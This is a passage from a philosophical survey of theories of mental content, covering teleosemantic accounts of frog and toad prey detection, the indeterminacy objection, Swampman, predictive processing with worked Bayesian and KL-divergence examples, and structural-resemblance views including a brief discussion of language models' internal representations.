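Millikan chooses food because the consumer, the prey-catching system, could feed the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped. Papineau chooses a flying insect because catching insects is specific to that system, while other parts of the frog swallow and digest them. Neander chooses the visible features because a frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured it for a sensitivity it never had. Shea's theory probably favours something closer to food because, like Millikan's, it depends on successful outcomes.

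The evidence from toads is more detailed. From the late 1960s, the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert put toads in a glass container, moved pieces of dark cardboard around it and counted how often each toad turned to follow. Toads often turned towards a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, and within limits they turned more often towards a longer strip. When Ewert stood the same strip on end, so that it moved at right angles to its length, they mostly ignored it. They tended to avoid large squares. Ewert also found cells in the toad's midbrain whose firing roughly matched these preferences.

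Neander thinks this kind of work supports her view. The scientists want to explain how a toad sorts shapes by size and movement, so they need a state that represents a configuration of visible features. On her theory, a healthy toad that turns towards the cardboard makes no mistake. Her theory still allows for mistakes, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

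On Millikan's theory, every toad that follows a strip of cardboard is mistaken, because cardboard isn't food. She can accept all of Ewert's results, since she distinguishes what causes a state from what it represents. Without that distinction, she argues, a tortoise couldn't think that there is chow in a certain direction, because nobody can see nutritional value. The experiments show a great deal about which shapes cause the toad's state, but not whether its content depends on those causes or on what the toad needs.

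Neander finds it odd to say that a healthy frog is in error when its visual system is doing exactly what it evolved to do. Papineau thinks she wrongly assumes that a trait can fail only if something is wrong with the animal, when an unhelpful environment can also make it fail. I think Papineau is right about failure in general, since a sperm can fail to reach an egg without being defective.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a more serious challenge to theories like Millikan's. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a brain state that is caused by red things and makes it approach them. Each morning it climbs a hill to see the red sunrise, so the snorf don't catch it, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state means something like *no snorf there*, although a kimu might never have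 seen a snorf and would approach a red flag surrounded by snorf.

Pietroski thinks the state obviously means *red*, as Neander's theory implies. Papineau replies that we are imagining a richer creature than the story describes. If the kimu also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, the state would mean *red* on his theory too, because only redness would be relevant to all these activities. If it does nothing except get them away from snorf, reading it as *no snorf there* is less strange.

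### The indeterminacy objection

The disagreement about frogs points to a general objection to teleosemantics:

1. A state's content depends on the function of the system that produces or uses it.
2. The function of a system is whatever its ancestors did that caused selection to favour them.
3. Ancestral frogs' prey-catching systems responded to small, dark, moving things. In this way they caught flies, and in this way they got food. All of this caused selection to favour the systems.
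4. So the system's function is equally to detect small, dark, moving things, to detect flies and to detect food.
5. These functions correspond to different contents, because they disagree about whether a snap at a pellet is a mistake.
6. So the system's function doesn't give the frog's state a single content.

If we then choose whichever description we like, the content depends on our choice, which a realist can't accept.

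Fodor's original version assumed that all the flies in the frog's environment were small, dark, moving things and vice versa, so snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process. A heart's pumping and thumping always went together, but only the pumping caused selection to favour hearts. This answers Fodor's version but not premise 3, since responding to small dark things and getting food both helped cause selection to favour the frog's system. Neander compares this to a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes. The change increased their oxygen uptake, which let them graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and health. Selection favoured it for all these effects.

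Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, gives a mathematical version of the indeterminacy problem. A creature called Democritus has a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and he then eats it. Suppose he meets 90 peaches, each of which adds 10 units to his fitness, and 10 orange balls, each of which subtracts 1. If the mechanism detects peaches, its 90 hits add 900 units and its 10 false alarms subtract 10, for a total of 890. If it detects orange round things, its 100 hits add an average of 8.9 units each, which also totals 890. Martínez shows that the totals match in general, because counting the false alarms as hits doesn't change how much the same events contribute to fitness. So we can't use fitness to decide which description is right.

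Millikan and Neander both reject the inference, since their theories have rules for choosing among a system's functions. The difficulty is deciding how many conditions to include in the content. Neander describes a male hoverfly that chases females. His ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so Millikan's rule seems to imply that he is mistaken if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. Millikan replies that a signal can represent only what its producer can detect. Martínez, however, argues that producers can detect these very specific conditions in the relevant sense.

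Papineau's specific functions exclude digestion and reproduction, but Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the frog's state shouldn't then mean *non-poisonous flying insect*, since no other part of the frog has the job of making sure its prey isn't poisonous. Neander's theory has the opposite problem. If her extra condition fails, it may place the state's content too far towards the cause, at a pattern of light on the retina.

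### Choosing a content, or living without one

Neander and Peter Schulte would settle the question by asking which content fits the best scientific explanation of what the animal does. *Frog food* fits badly because it leaves out the size, darkness and motion that explain why frogs snap at pellets, and it includes nutritional value, which their eyes can't detect. Moreover, according to mainstream theories of vision, visual systems represent the surface features of objects before anything deeper.

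This is a better test than intuition, which gives different philosophers different answers. But its result depends on what we want to explain. An explanation of how the toad tells a worm from a cardboard square doesn't need to mention food, while an explanation of why snapping keeps toads alive does. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu by arguing that ascriptions of content should make sense of behaviour, and avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Egan uses the frog to argue that the choice of content depends partly on our explanatory purposes, and the test does little to refute her.

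Martínez proposes to build the content out of all the candidates. A fly's size, nutritional value and DNA occur together because biological mechanisms keep them together. Philosophers call such a group a *homeostatic property cluster*, and some think that species are clusters of this kind. Martínez collects the properties that the system has the function of indicating, finds the mechanism that keeps them together and chooses the smallest cluster that includes them all. For the frog, the result is roughly *fly*. Martínez requires the smallest cluster because larger mechanisms may contain smaller ones. Without that requirement, the frog's state might represent the whole Earth if the Earth regulates itself, as the Gaia hypothesis claims.

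Artiga raises two difficulties for Martínez's account. First, patterns of light on the retina are also candidates, and the account does not appeal to a consumer that would exclude them. Second, it is doubtful that everything an animal can represent is a cluster of this kind, since redness may not be.

Artiga's own solution is to use Millikan's consumer to exclude the light, and then to choose the remaining property that best explains why the others go together. Cystic fibrosis, for example, explains why the same patients often have inflamed lungs and fertility problems, but neither of these explains cystic fibrosis. Artiga applies the idea to dragonfly neurons that fire only when a small target, one or two degrees across, moves in a particular direction through the right part of the visual field. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time.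 If we pretend that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, being a mosquito explains why the prey is both small and nutritious, so on Artiga's account the neurons represent mosquitoes.

Artiga openly assumes that one property explains another independently of anyone's interests. A realist about content needs that assumption. If the *best* explanation varies with what we want to know, the theory again depends on the describer's purposes.

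Bergman accepts that the frog's state has no single content. Philosophers in this debate disagree about what a successful theory should say about the frog, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no unique right answer. That inference is rather weak, since people also disagree about questions that have only one answer. But he is right that indeterminacy needn't make every content acceptable. *Pellet* isn't a candidate, for example, because pellets never helped a frog to survive.

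In 2021 he compared the frog's state to a vague word such as "bald", which is useful although it has no precise boundary. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, and instead sets two tests that he thinks teleosemantics can pass. A theory that leaves content indeterminate should account for the contents people actually ascribe, and it should explain how content can serve its theoretical purposes, including allowing for mistakes and making sense of behaviour.

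Bergman also argues that indeterminacy in the content of frogs' states needn't extend to human beliefs, because beliefs take part in inference. Believing that there is food on one's plate leads to different conclusions than believing that there is a fly on it. If he is right, a realist can hold that the frog's state has several contents whether or not anyone describes it. But a snap at a pellet is then a mistake given some of these contents but not others, so there is no simple answer to whether the frog has made a mistake.

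### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to discuss philosophy, and nobody can tell him from Davidson. Most people feel that Swampman has thoughts, even if he can't really remember a life he didn't live.

But Swampman has no ancestors, and nothing has selected any of his parts. On the selected-effect definition his parts therefore have no functions, so on the standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates the reasoning with a man who has a heart attack just as a duplicate of him appears. The man's heart is failing to perform its function, but the duplicate's "heart" has no function to fail at. By the same reasoning,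 Swampman's brain states can't be wrong, and states that can't be right or wrong have no content.

The case is troubling because we use content to explain things, and history seems irrelevant to those explanations. In Papineau's example, someone believes that there are lobsters in a bay and puts his traps there, and if the belief is true, he catches lobsters. If Swampman did the same, the same explanation of his catch would seem just as good. Consciousness makes the problem worse. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has an experience of red when he looks at a tomato. It then presumably seems to him that something is red, which is already a state with content.

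Millikan and Neander say the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is wrong. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but water is H₂O, so they weren't imagining a real possibility. Likewise, if having content consists in having the right history, a Swampman with thoughts isn't possible. Neander adds that anything in nature as well organised as an eye has a history of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from organisation, and this habit misleads us in such a bizarre case. Both philosophers also deny that Swampman could acquire content by learning, since learning relies on perceptual capacities that already have functions.

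Papineau once held the same view. He now thinks Swampman might well have thoughts, but that this possibility doesn't threaten the theory. On his view, teleosemantics is a claim about what constitutes representation in the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. If a real Swampman turned up, the theory would be false, but none has. Schulte objects that a theory that reduces content to selection can't allow even the possibility of content without selection. The comparison with water favours Schulte, because it would be hard to maintain that water just is H₂O if some possible water had no hydrogen.

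Papineau also argues that scientists can't in practice work out what the parts of a complicated system do without considering what they are for, so leaving history out gains nothing. This is good advice for biologists, but it doesn't show that content *consists* in history.

On Shea's theory, Swampman's lack of content wouldn't last long. When he first appears, his behaviour has no task functions because nothing has yet stabilised it. But learning and contributions to survival can both stabilise outcomes, so his states can begin to have contents once he has learned from his actions or they have kept him alive for a while. Lalor also thinks Swampman's states would soon acquire content. If Swampman waves a hand at a fly and keeps waving because the fly is still there, his state is already about the fly. These views are less shocking than one on which he never has thoughts, but they still imply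 that he has none in his first moments, when he seems just like Davidson.

Other philosophers give up the appeal to history. Bence Nanay thinks, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman has functions from the start, though critics doubt that the account is satisfactory.

Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics gives content to too many things. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things represent, including bacteria and plants, but Burge thinks nothing about a bacterium needs a psychological explanation. Schulte suggests requiring perceptual constancy, such as the ability to track an object's size as its distance changes. Artiga and Shea defend attributing content more widely.

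### Thoughts that selection never shaped

Frogs have lived among flies for long enough that natural selection could give them a state that represents flies. But iPhones are too recent for selection to have favoured a gene for thinking about them. Selection also can't have favoured people for responding to quarks, because quarks are everywhere and make no difference to which animals survive. And a wish to change the past has never helped to change it.

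Papineau's reply begins with Millikan's idea of a *derived* function. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever is behind it. When the chameleon sits on a branch of an unusual brown, that shade has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour. The honeybee's new dance gets its function in the same way. Human thought also combines old parts in new ways. Papineau doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, but the thought can get its content from the system that combines concepts.

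Teleosemanticists still have to explain how the concepts TABLE and TOOTHPICK get *their* contents. Papineau suggests that learning is a kind of selection. If a response persists in a child because it had a certain effect, producing that effect becomes the response's function. Children also pick up ways of thinking from their parents, and selection can favour these without genetic change.

This could work for tables, which people use and bump into. It is much less clear how it would work for quarks or democracy, where nobody has identified an effect that would favour the right concept over a similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the most serious objection to teleosemantics, though it adds that no other naturalistic theory has explained such concepts either. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that functions can account for mental content at all. *Teleosemantics and the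 hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2022) rejects their objection.

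## Predictive processing: content as a model that resembles the world

A street map can guide someone to a square they have never visited because the lines on the paper form the same pattern as the streets. We don't need a separate account of causes or selection to explain what each line represents. If the brain contained something like a map of the world, a brain state could be about a particular thing because of its place in the whole pattern.

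The old idea that representations resemble what they represent has returned with *predictive processing*. According to this theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. It is still an open question whether brains work this way, so the account of content that goes with the theory depends on what neuroscientists find.

### Predictions down, errors up

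Sensory input doesn't settle what caused it. A live dog and a recording can make the same sound, and one dog can make many different sounds. According to predictive processing, the brain handles this uncertainty with a *generative model*, which encodes how hidden causes produce sensory input and can predict that input. The model's lower layers predict fast, fine-grained changes, such as which receptors in the eye will be active a moment from now, and its higher layers predict slower, broader patterns. An example of a slower pattern, from *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024), is how a friend's temperament changes after the birth of a first child.

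The layers exchange signals in a repeating cycle:

1. Each layer sends the layer below a prediction of that layer's activity.
2. The lower layer compares the prediction with its actual activity. At the very bottom, the comparison is with the input from the senses.
3. The lower layer sends back the difference, or *prediction error*.
4. The higher layer adjusts its predictions to reduce the error, and passes up whatever it can't account for.

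The cycle repeats until the system has made the error as small as it can. A prediction in this sense is a pattern of neural signals that the person is usually unaware of.

Movement can also reduce error. When Anna reaches for a light switch, her brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already stretching out. Her arm is still at her side, so the prediction is wrong, and unless the brain changes it, the error will last until her arm moves. In perception the brain changes its predictions to fit the input, but in action it moves the body so that the input matches what it predicted. Supporters of the theory call this *active inference*.

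### One update in numbers

How far should an estimate move when new evidence disagrees with it? Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, give the answer for a simple case, in which the old estimate and the new evidence each have a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance. The *precision* of each is 1 divided by its variance, so a reliable source has a high precision. Then:

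new estimate = old estimate + weight × prediction error

weight = precision of evidence / (precision of old estimate + precision of evidence)

Suppose Anna hears a dog barking in the dark. Before the bark, her brain's estimate of the dog's distance has a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 4. An estimate based on the bark alone would have a mean of 14 metres and a variance of 1.

- The prediction error is 14 − 10 = 4.
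- The precisions are 1/4 = 0.25 for the old estimate and 1/1 = 1 for the bark.
- The weight is 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8.
- The new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 metres.

The estimate moves most of the way towards the bark because the bark is more reliable than the earlier estimate. If traffic noise raised the bark's variance to 16, the weight would be only 0.2 and the estimate would move to 10.8. Precisions add, so after the first bark Anna's estimate has a precision of 1.25. A second bark that also points to 14 metres gets a weight of about 0.44 and moves the estimate only to about 13.6.

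Giving new errors less and less weight makes sense if the dog stays where it is. But if the dog wanders off after a hundred barks from one spot, the system will treat the new sounds as noise. To solve this, Kiefer and Hohwy add a higher layer that models a further cause, such as an owner who takes the dog for walks. When the owner is around, the system gives new errors more weight again. A brain that does this well has to encode how owners affect dogs and how dogs affect sounds, as well as which sounds go with which dogs. Supporters of the resemblance theory base their account of content on these relations.

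### Structural similarity

Patterns of neural firing don't look like dogs, so the resemblance can't be a matter of shared colour or shape. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, uses a definition that Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave in 2004. It compares two systems, each a set of objects with relations among them. One is structurally similar to the other if:

- at least some objects in the one map one-to-one onto objects in the other;
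- at least some relations in the one map one-to-one onto relations in the other;
- whenever one of these relations holds between objects in the first system, the corresponding relation holds between the corresponding objects in the second.

On a map of Austria, three dots correspond to Salzburg, Linz and Vienna, and being further left corresponds to being further west. The dots appear in that order from left to right, and the cities lie in the same order from west to east. The dots needn't have anything else in common with the cities, because the definition requires only *some* objects and relations to correspond. The colour of the ink doesn't matter, and the map can leave out most of Austria.

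The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski argues that generative models resemble the world in a similar way, except that the relations are probabilities and causal links instead of distances. Pain and Mann illustrate his proposal with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The rat's model encodes how likely certain sights and sensations are if a lever is present, and these likelihoods match the effects that levers have on rats. One state in the model influences another in the way that pressing the lever leads to food. If working levers are more common than dummies in the rat's surroundings, the model assigns a higher probability to a working lever than to a dummy before any evidence comes in.

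On this view, content belongs primarily to the whole model. A single dot doesn't resemble Linz, and it stands for Linz only because of its position among the other dots. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that, as a result, we can't work out what one part of a model is about without also working out what the other parts are about. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, argues that the theory's layered structure places specific limits on the contents we can ascribe.

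Covariance therefore matters much less here than it did for Dretske. A good model of dogs will contain a state that usually occurs when dogs are present, and a researcher can use this correlation to find out what the state is about. But for Kiefer and Hohwy, the correlation results from having a good model and isn't what gives the state its content. This helps the theory explain imagination, where people think about things that aren't affecting them and may not exist.

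### A pile of clothes in the dark

Structural similarity alone doesn't make something a representation. A key has to match its lock, but nobody thinks that a key represents a lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds three further conditions, all of which maps meet. In Facchin's summary, a state of a system is a structural representation of a target only if:

1. it is structurally similar to the target;
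2. it guides the system's actions towards the target;
3. it can do this when it is cut off from the target;
4. the system can detect the state's errors.

Pain and Mann describe a case that we can use to test the conditions. Someone, say Anna, wakes in the night and sees a sinister figure in the corner of the bedroom. She sits up, turns on the light, and sees that the figure is a pile of clothes on a chair.

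Anna's model presumably shares some structure with her surroundings. In the model, as in the world, people have faces and move about, clothes stay where she drops them, and a lamp makes both easier to see. Her mistake doesn't count against this. Kiefer and Hohwy distinguish a model with the wrong structure from a good model that someone applies wrongly. Anna's mistake is of the second kind, like that of a walker who has an accurate map of Salzburg but thinks she is on the other side of the river.

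The model also guides what she does, and the resemblance helps explain why she succeeds. If the model had the light switch on the wrong wall, she would feel for it in the wrong place. Philosophers call this kind of similarity *exploitable*. It requires that later processing in the system be sensitive to the relations in the model that resemble those in the world, and that the things these relations correspond to matter to what the system is doing.

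Anna's state meets the third condition in an odd way. It gets her out of bed although it can't be in causal contact with the intruder, because there isn't one. But the clothes are affecting her eyes the whole time. Imagination is a clearer case. If Anna lies awake the next night with her eyes shut and plans what she would do about a burglar, her model has to work without any input from the room.

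When the light comes on, the model predicts a face and a body, and the input fits neither. The error rises until the brain switches to the hypothesis that there are clothes on the chair. So the system detects its mistake, but only because Anna acted. In the dark, the false hypothesis had kept the error low. A large error also doesn't show what has gone wrong, since a bad model and a good model used in the wrong place can fail in the same way.

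### Measuring misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy propose to measure how badly a system misrepresents things. They start from the fact that exact Bayesian reasoning is often impossible in practice, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible cause of the input. The brain instead forms an approximate estimate, *q*, of how probable each hypothesis is. They compare *q* with *p*, the probabilities that exact reasoning from the brain's own model would give. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

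KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = the sum, over all hypotheses, of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and otherwise positive. Suppose that in the dark Anna's brain gives a probability of 0.9 to an intruder and 0.1 to a pile of clothes, while exact reasoning from her model would give 0.6 and 0.4. Then:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

The unit is the nat, the unit of information when we use natural logarithms. The order matters, since starting from *p* instead of *q* gives about 0.31.

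It may seem that the brain can't reduce its distance from an answer it is unable to work out. It can do so indirectly, by reducing a quantity called *free energy*:

free energy = surprise + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

Surprise here is a technical term for how improbable the input is according to the model. Suppose Anna's model gives a probability of 0.06 to there being an intruder who produces exactly this input, and 0.04 to there being clothes that produce it. The input then has a total probability of 0.10, and its surprise is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. We can calculate the free energy directly from *q* and the two smaller figures:

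0.9 × ln(0.9/0.06) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.04) ≈ 2.53

The free energy exceeds the surprise by 0.23, which is the divergence. Once the input has arrived, its surprise is fixed, so any change to *q* that lowers the free energy lowers the divergence by the same amount. This method is unnecessary for two hypotheses, because the sum is easy to do directly. Nobody could do the sum for millions of possible causes, but a system could still move *q* in the direction that lowers the free energy.

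The divergence between *q* and *p* compares two sets of probabilities that are both in Anna's head. It would have been zero if her estimate had been 0.6 and 0.4, even though the shape she thought was probably an intruder was a pair of trousers. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an external measure, which compares *p* with the true probabilities. Suppose that a shape like this in a bedroom like Anna's is an intruder one time in a hundred. The divergence of her model from the world is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99), or about 2.09 nats. Anna's brain can't calculate this figure, because it has no independent access to the true probabilities. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal measure to follow the external one over time, because sensory input keeps correcting the model.

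Even the external measure doesn't show whether Anna is wrong on a particular night. If her model matched the true probabilities perfectly, she would bet on clothes every time and be wrong about one time in a hundred, but both divergences would still be zero on the nights she was wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy acknowledge this and present their measures as capturing average misrepresentation.

We can't learn from these figures what gives Anna's states their content, because to calculate them we first have to know which state stands for an intruder and which for clothes. In *Enactivism and predictive processing*, Kirchhoff and Robertson make the related objection that the divergence measures information, that it is equivalent to covariance, and that covariance isn't enough for content. This is a good reason not to treat the divergence as the source of content. It is less of a problem for Kiefer and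 Hohwy's position as a whole, because they think content comes from the model's structure and use the divergence only to measure the model's inaccuracy.

### Is resemblance too cheap?

Two old objections to resemblance theories are that any two things resemble each other in some respect, and that resemblance runs in both directions while representation doesn't. Austria resembles a map of Austria, for example, but doesn't represent it. The usual reply is that only an exploitable similarity counts. People use the map as a guide to Austria, not the reverse.

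Exploitability excludes silly cases, but it also helps select a model's target. A model in Anna's brain resembles everything that has the same structure, just as the photograph resembles both twins. The structure limits the possible targets, but something else has to select one of them.

Kiefer and Hohwy see this difficulty in the case of imagination. If the target had to be something that the person deals with successfully, nobody could imagine a place that doesn't exist. They conclude that a model primarily represents a *possible* world with a certain causal structure, and that perception and action are special cases in which we compare that world with the actual one. On this account, much of content depends on what is inside the head, as it does in theories that explain a state's content by its role in inference. For example, someone whose model leads them to infer "The street is wet"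 from "It's raining" has a state that functions as a belief about rain.

But if a model represents whichever possible world fits it exactly, it can't misrepresent anything. Kiefer and Hohwy recognize this and say we need an independent standard of comparison, which is usually the actual world but might be a story. They don't explain in detail what makes one standard the right one on a given occasion. When Anna takes the clothes for an intruder, the standard is obviously her bedroom. A naturalistic theory has to explain why, and the most likely explanations appeal to what is causing her experience or to what her visual system is for.

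### Where is the model?

Facchin instead questions whether anything in the brain bears this resemblance. Gładziejewski argues that we can treat a generative model as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. Such a graph does share the structure of what it depicts, but it is a mathematical object, and the vehicle of a representation is supposed to be physical. A diagram of the London Underground resembles the railway, but that doesn't show that anything in a passenger's head does. A mathematical object also can't move an arm, so a brain can't exploit a resemblance between the graph and the world.

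An obvious reply is that neuroscientists have matched some graphs from the predictive processing literature to circuits in the cortex. But Facchin points out that these graphs show how messages pass between groups of neurons, not how things like dogs or bedrooms are structured, so a circuit can resemble one of them without resembling anything outside the skull.

Facchin thinks artificial neural networks count against the resemblance theory, even though some of them contain generative models and roughly approximate real neural machinery. Such a network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. If a network that recognises dogs then learns to recognise sheep, the same weights change to serve both purposes. So no single weight maps one-to-one onto anything in the world.

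We could relax the definition and let one part of the vehicle correspond to several things. Suppose one part of a state corresponds to Anna, another part corresponds to both dogs and sheep, and the relation between the parts corresponds to being near. The state is accurate if Anna is near either animal, so its content is *Anna is near a dog or a sheep*. This is the disjunction problem that arose for covariance theories.

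Another option is to look for the resemblance in the network's activity instead of its weights. If we treat each pattern of activity as a point in a space, the arrangement of the points in a trained network often mirrors relations in the world. Facchin replies that this space is abstract too, because the network has only one pattern of activity at any moment and the rest are merely possible. Besides, a network becomes more accurate when its weights change, so it would be strange if the weights had no part in the resemblance that is supposed to make it accurate.

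Large language models have become a test case for these questions. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small model of this type on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then recover the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using the correspondence to make its predictions. But lists of legal moves also match the board's structure, and it isn't clear why the model's states should be about boards instead of lists. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that what the states are about depends on their function, and that training can give them one, for instance when people reward a model for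 getting facts right. If they are right, explaining how language models could have content about the world takes something like teleosemantics as well as structure.

Kiefer and Hohwy locate the resemblance in the causal relations between patterns of activity across the brain. Facchin thinks this is an improvement, because it gives individual patterns contents of their own. His main objection is that it makes the entire brain the representation, and the brain is never out of causal contact with the world, so it fails Gładziejewski's third condition. This seems too strict, because a phone that someone carries around Salzburg is in causal contact with the city all day, and the map on it is still a map. The argument about weights is harder to answer, though it doesn't prove that brains lack structural representations. Facchin claims only that nobody has yet given a good reason to think that generative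 models are structural representations. A graph of a particular part of the world, together with evidence that patterns of neural activity share its structure, would be such a reason.

### Reading the theory without representations

Some philosophers accept predictive processing but doubt that it requires representations. Dolega, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, distinguishes conservative readings, on which the theory explains so much because it posits a rich set of nested, genuine representations, from more radical ones, on which some parts of the machinery aren't full representations. Facchin cites a 2018 paper by Adrian Downey as a fictionalist reading.

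Orlandi has argued that the brain's prior probabilities are merely biases. They incline the visual system towards some responses rather than others, much as a camber in the road inclines a car to one side, and they are neither true nor false. She explains the visual system's responses mostly by regularities in natural scenes. On her view, the brain responds to a certain pattern on the retina as a single contour because that pattern usually comes from a single contour.

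Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a prior on its own isn't like a map, just as a dot on its own isn't, and claim only that the whole network is. They also think Orlandi's explanation leaves out the difficult part, which is how a brain manages to respond to a certain pattern as a contour. The fact that contours usually cause the pattern explains only why this response is useful. They answer that the brain does this using a model in which contours cause such patterns.

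Kiefer and Hohwy support this with research on unsupervised machine learning. A network trained only on photographs, with no labels for the objects in them, can learn which pixels tend to occur together as edges, which edges as shapes, and which shapes as objects. They think it would be hard even to describe what the network has achieved without saying that it has learned useful representations.

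That may be so, but it doesn't refute a fictionalist. Facchin separates the claim that our best explanations need to mention representations from the claim that brains really contain them. Fictionalists accept the first claim and deny the second. The difficulty of describing these networks without mentioning representations supports only the first claim. To support the second, a realist needs evidence about the vehicles, and Facchin's objection concerns that evidence.

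### Resemblance for models, functions for signals

Pain and Mann think that resemblance explains only part of the content in a predictive brain. It suits models, which last a long time and have a lot of internal structure. For predictions and prediction errors, which are brief signals passed between models, they use Millikan's theory that a signal's content depends on what the system using it needs.

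When a higher model sends a prediction to a lower one, the higher model is the producer and the lower one the consumer. Pain and Mann say the function of both is to reduce prediction error over the long run. The lower model does this better when it responds to the signal than when it doesn't, and they argue that we can't fully explain its success unless the signal corresponds to something outside. In Anna's bedroom, the signals at first have the content *there is a sinister figure*, which is false. They also have the content *turn on the light*, which is an instruction and can't be true or false.

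An error signal travels the other way, and its content is that a prediction was wrong by a certain amount. It therefore represents another representation. Pain and Mann take this idea from Shea, who had argued for it for signals that compare an expected reward with the actual one.

Pain and Mann consider two objections. The first is that the higher model seems badly placed to inform the lower one about the world, because it is further from the senses. They compare the higher model to an analyst who never leaves the house and depends on letters from many forgetful servants. By combining the letters, the analyst can tell each servant things that the servant never knew or has forgotten. The second objection is that a model can't get its content from error signals that are themselves about representations. They reply that error signals keep a model accurate, but its content comes from resemblance.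 The model might begin with a rough inborn structure, which experience would then refine.

This combination has an advantage because functions can help to select a target when a model resembles several things. But it also inherits the indeterminacy problem of teleosemantics, since a signal that helps people to avoid burglars might mean *intruder*, *danger* or *upright human shape*. Pain and Mann also assume that a model that reduces error in the long run becomes more accurate about the world. They admit that this can fail in particular cases, and Anna's experience in the dark is one of them.

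Their account of action is awkward too, because it could mean that every successful action begins with a misrepresentation. A rat about to press a lever predicts the sensations of a lever that is already down, and this prediction is false if taken as a description. Pain and Mann mention an alternative on which the prediction concerns the near future and the rat makes it true by acting. The two readings differ on how many mistakes brains make, and it is hard to see what experiment would decide between them.

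### Free energy and "as if" beliefs

The most ambitious version of predictive processing applies to far more than brains. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, any organism that stays alive must keep to the limited range of states that are normal for its kind. A fish on land is in a highly surprising state, in the technical sense that fish are rarely found there, and it will soon die. Organisms can't calculate surprise directly, since this would require complete knowledge of what causes their sensory states. But free energy is never lower than surprise, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

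Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and Inês Hipólito argued in 2020 that this mathematics yields a theory of content. A boundary of sensory and active states separates an organism's internal states from the states outside it. If we know the state of the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones. Each boundary state therefore corresponds to an average internal state and to a set of probabilities for what is outside, and we can pair the two. An internal state then encodes probabilities about the world, and the organism behaves *as if* it had beliefs. Ramstead and colleagues think this gives the organism genuine content of a thin, mathematical sort, although the external causes in its model need not exist. They leave it to future work to show that the account allows for misrepresentation.

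They describe the position both as a kind of instrumentalism, on which scientific models are useful fictions, and as a nuanced realism. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson find this combination incoherent, and think the case for instrumentalism rests on a mistake they call the literalist fallacy. The mistake is to infer that, because organisms don't literally minimise a mathematical quantity called free energy, models that describe them as doing so are only useful instruments. Physicists describe balls rolling down frictionless planes, and although no such planes exist, we can still learn something true about real balls from these models. A realist about science can accept idealised models if they are approximately true, or if scientists can gradually make them more accurate.

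Kirchhoff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Bayesian inference. Presumably no brain assigns numbers to hypotheses and multiplies them, but Kirchhoff and colleagues quote Hohwy's suggestion that a brain can still literally carry out *approximate* inference if its states come close to those that exact inference would produce.

This is a convincing defence of the scientists' models, but it doesn't settle whether organisms have mental content. Meteorologists' model of a hurricane can be approximately true even though the hurricane doesn't represent anything. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree with Thomas van Es, an instrumentalist, that the generative model is a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations between an organism and its surroundings. They also accept that the free energy principle applies to more than living things. If its mathematics were enough for content,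 some lifeless systems would have beliefs of the "as if" kind too. Even if the scientists' model of the brain is true, a realist still has to show that the brain contains a model of its own and uses it.

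## Indeterminacy of meaning and the role of interpretation

Even if neuroscientists found a model in the brain, a realist would still have to explain why one part of it stands for rabbits and not for something else that fits the same place in the pattern. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke each set out an argument that nothing settles questions like this. If these arguments work, such questions about what people mean have no answer, rather than one that is hard to find.

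The best-known examples of indeterminacy are about words, but they matter for thoughts too. If Anna's word "rabbit" could refer equally well to rabbits or to parts of rabbits, then the belief she expresses with it could equally well be about either.

### Rabbits or rabbit parts

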